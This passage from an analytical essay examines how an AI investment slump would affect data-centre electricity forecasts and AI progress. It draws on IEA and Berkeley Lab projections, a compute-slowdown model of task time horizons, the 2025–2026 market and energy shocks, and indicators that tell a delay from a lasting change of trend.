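The Energy Crisis scenario has the reversal that the stock models lack, but an energy shortage causes it, not a loss of investor confidence. Electricity use drops 72% in six years, which is hard to explain by lower purchases alone. If servers last five years and power per server stays constant, companies would have to cut their purchases by more than four-fifths and keep them at that level. A smaller cut would be enough only if operators also switched off working machines, which could happen if governments rationed power.

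The scenarios are also high for the near term. Even Limits to Growth, the lowest of them in 2030, is above the 465 TWh that the IEA projects for AI-focused data centres in its Base Case. The two totals may not cover exactly the same equipment, but a scenario of constrained growth should not normally exceed another forecaster's central projection. Schneider Electric's later version for the United States, *The triangle that explains AI's energy problem* (2025), is more cautious. It gives 127 TWh for 2030 if grid connection delays and shortages of transformers and workers hold AI back, and 504 TWh if nothing does.

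Paccou and Wijnhoven offer the scenarios as tools for thinking, not predictions, and attach no probabilities to them. Their contribution is a model in which limited power supply can not only slow growth but also cause an overshoot and a collapse. Most forecasters treat it only as a ceiling that slows growth. The model does not cover a slump that starts in the bond market.

### How slower compute growth would delay AI

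A slump would also slow AI progress, which depends on computing for training and research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates by how much, using a metric called "time horizon" from the research organisation METR. Time horizon is the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

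Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute used for research experiments. The second equation describes how quickly algorithms improve. A larger β means new ideas become harder to find sooner, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

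Time horizon and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that the two are proportional:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute means going from fourfold to twofold growth a year. The time horizon's doubling time would then lengthen from seven months to fourteen. Moving from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at the old pace and almost nine at the new one.

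Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. Growth in that projection slows from about 2028. They assumed that the budget would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that the amount of computing each dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
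|---|---|
| One-week tasks, completed half of the time | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, completed half of the time | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, completed 80% of the time | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, completed half of the time, if extra computing brings diminishing returns | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to take place after growth has slowed.

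The most contestable assumption is that only computing for experiments limits algorithmic progress. This rules out what the paper calls a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. If AI systems could make up for missing experiments, a slump would slow progress much less than the table suggests. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version in which human researchers contribute to progress. In that version, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, provided that staff numbers keep growing.

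The experimental evidence is thin. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where each family's models share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, so they also ran the case with diminishing returns. They call the results consistent with the theory but not decisive.

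The forecast also describes slower growth, not a halt. If a slump held computing flat, the proportional rule would imply no progress, which is too pessimistic because researchers would keep finding better algorithms with the computing they had. Suppose β is 1, so a fixed amount of experimenting adds a fixed amount to efficiency each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency now grows about 3.5-fold a year. Starting at that rate, three years of flat computing would raise efficiency almost fivefold, compared with more than fortyfold on the old trend. By their estimate of how time horizon responds, the time horizon would roughly double, compared with a 35-fold increase on the old trend.

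Slower progress could in turn deepen the slump, because investors fund larger systems expecting them to do more. In the IEA's Headwinds Case, weak adoption reduces investment, while in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, reduced investment slows progress. Neither forecast includes the full feedback loop, so both may underestimate how long a slump would last.

### The shocks of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. Investors worried that if good AI needed fewer chips, the industry might be overbuilding, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value on 27 January.

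Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the large technology companies kept investing, so there was no sign of a slump in electricity use. Berkeley Lab's two latest editions, one from before the DeepSeek shock and one from after, also give similar forecasts for 2028. The IEA's forecasts are less informative because its first detailed projection came out in April 2025, when its analysts already knew about DeepSeek.

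Models were also already getting cheaper. The IEA cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a model that needed a third of the computing of one released a year earlier would have been on trend. Lower costs also attract more use, which economists call the Jevons paradox. According to the IEA, major model providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue quintupled over the year to early 2026.

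A second warning from the stock market came later in 2025. The IEA reports that the largest cloud companies gained about $2 trillion in market value between March and October, after which their value stopped rising. "Neo-clouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, gained about $0.5 trillion and had lost almost all of it by February 2026. The large companies still kept raising their spending in 2026, the second time that spending had not followed a warning from share prices.

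The next sign of a slump could be more serious because AI companies now rely more on debt, and those that borrow to build have to stop when lenders stop lending. They issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, according to the IEA. China has also had a partial slowdown. Senior officials, including the president, warned against overinvestment in data centres, and developers cancelled many projects.

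The 2026 shock came from energy, when the conflict in the Middle East temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), average wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which rely on imported gas, introduced emergency measures that cut electricity use. World electricity demand was still expected to grow 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, up from 3% in 2025.

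This was a weak test of data-centre forecasts because the United States, the largest market, escaped most of the shock. Its average wholesale prices were almost unchanged, and its electricity demand was still on course to grow nearly 2% in 2026. In April the IEA left its central projection for data centres worldwide almost unchanged from 2025, but said the wider effects of the conflict were still unknown.

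The conflict also threatened chip production. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, and the fighting damaged its plants. Chip factories use helium for cooling and have no substitute for it. Factories in South Korea and Taiwan had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. When the IEA described the problem in April, manufacturers were drawing on stocks and other suppliers. A forecast based only on GDP or companies' spending plans would have missed this risk, although a long shortage would reduce server shipments as a slump does.

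### Telling a delay from a change of trend

In the worked example, the installed base in year 1 is the same whether the slump lasts one year or is permanent. Forecasters who want to tell the two cases apart sooner have to watch quantities that change before the installed base does.

| Signal | If the slump only delays growth | If the trend has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI services | Keeps growing, so existing servers get busier | Slows, so servers stand idle |
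| Chip rental and memory prices | Dip, then recover as spare capacity fills | Stay low |
| New server orders | Return to the old path within a year or two | Settle at a lower level or growth rate |
| Suppliers' expansion plans | Factories go ahead, perhaps late | Companies cancel them |

Use of AI services is the most informative of the four, because it shows whether companies will need to buy again. Suppose use grows 30% a year while the installed base and the work each request needs stay the same. Average utilisation would rise from 32% to 70% in three years, and operators would run short of capacity at busy hours well before then. They would have to resume buying, so the slump would only delay their purchases. Better software could lengthen the pause by reducing the computing each request needs. There are no comprehensive statistics on AI use, so analysts have to estimate it from what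 companies choose to disclose.

Prices help distinguish weak demand from short supply. Shipments fall in both cases, but prices rise and inventories shrink in a shortage, while prices fall and inventories grow in a slump. By early 2026 memory prices had risen about tenfold since late 2024, so a fall in shipments that year would have suggested a shortage. A forecaster who attributed it to weak demand would have lowered the long-range projection for the wrong reason.

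Suppliers' decisions can turn a delay into a lasting loss. A new memory factory takes about two years to start production. If manufacturers cancelled new factories during a one-year slump, chip supply would limit the recovery even after buyers returned, and shipments would resume from the lower level, as in the table's third row. The base would then be 143 in year 5 instead of 346. In the energy industry, the risk depends partly on how firm the contracts are. Operators of existing nuclear plants have 7.1 GW of power-purchase agreements with AI-related companies, most of them firm and some lasting up to 25 years. Technology companies have also signed up for 45 GW from small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant, but mostly under looser agreements, which they would probably cancel first.

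Connection requests are a poor signal of a slump. Large-load requests in the Texas queue rose from about 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The queue could halve because speculators left, even if developers still intended to build the same projects.

Past downturns give little basis for estimating the odds that a slump will lower long-run growth. American data-centre electricity use doubled across the dot-com bust, but server shipments never regained their old growth rate after the 2008 recession. In 2002 or 2009, service use and orders would have given forecasters better evidence than GDP alone, but they might still have had to wait a year or two to tell whether growth would recover.

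Utilities can't always wait that long. The IEA estimates that data centres will need between $0.5 trillion and $1 trillion of energy investment by 2030, depending on the scenario. In 24 American states, regulators or utilities have approved or proposed rules that, like AEP Ohio's tariff, shift some of the risk to data-centre companies. Some of these rules require minimum payments for up to 20 years. They protect a utility from a misread slump better than an improved forecast would, though households may still pay for part of any unused capacity.

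Meter readings will be the last data to show a slump. If the EIA runs its proposed survey yearly, a slump that began in 2027 would first appear in the answers it collects in 2028.
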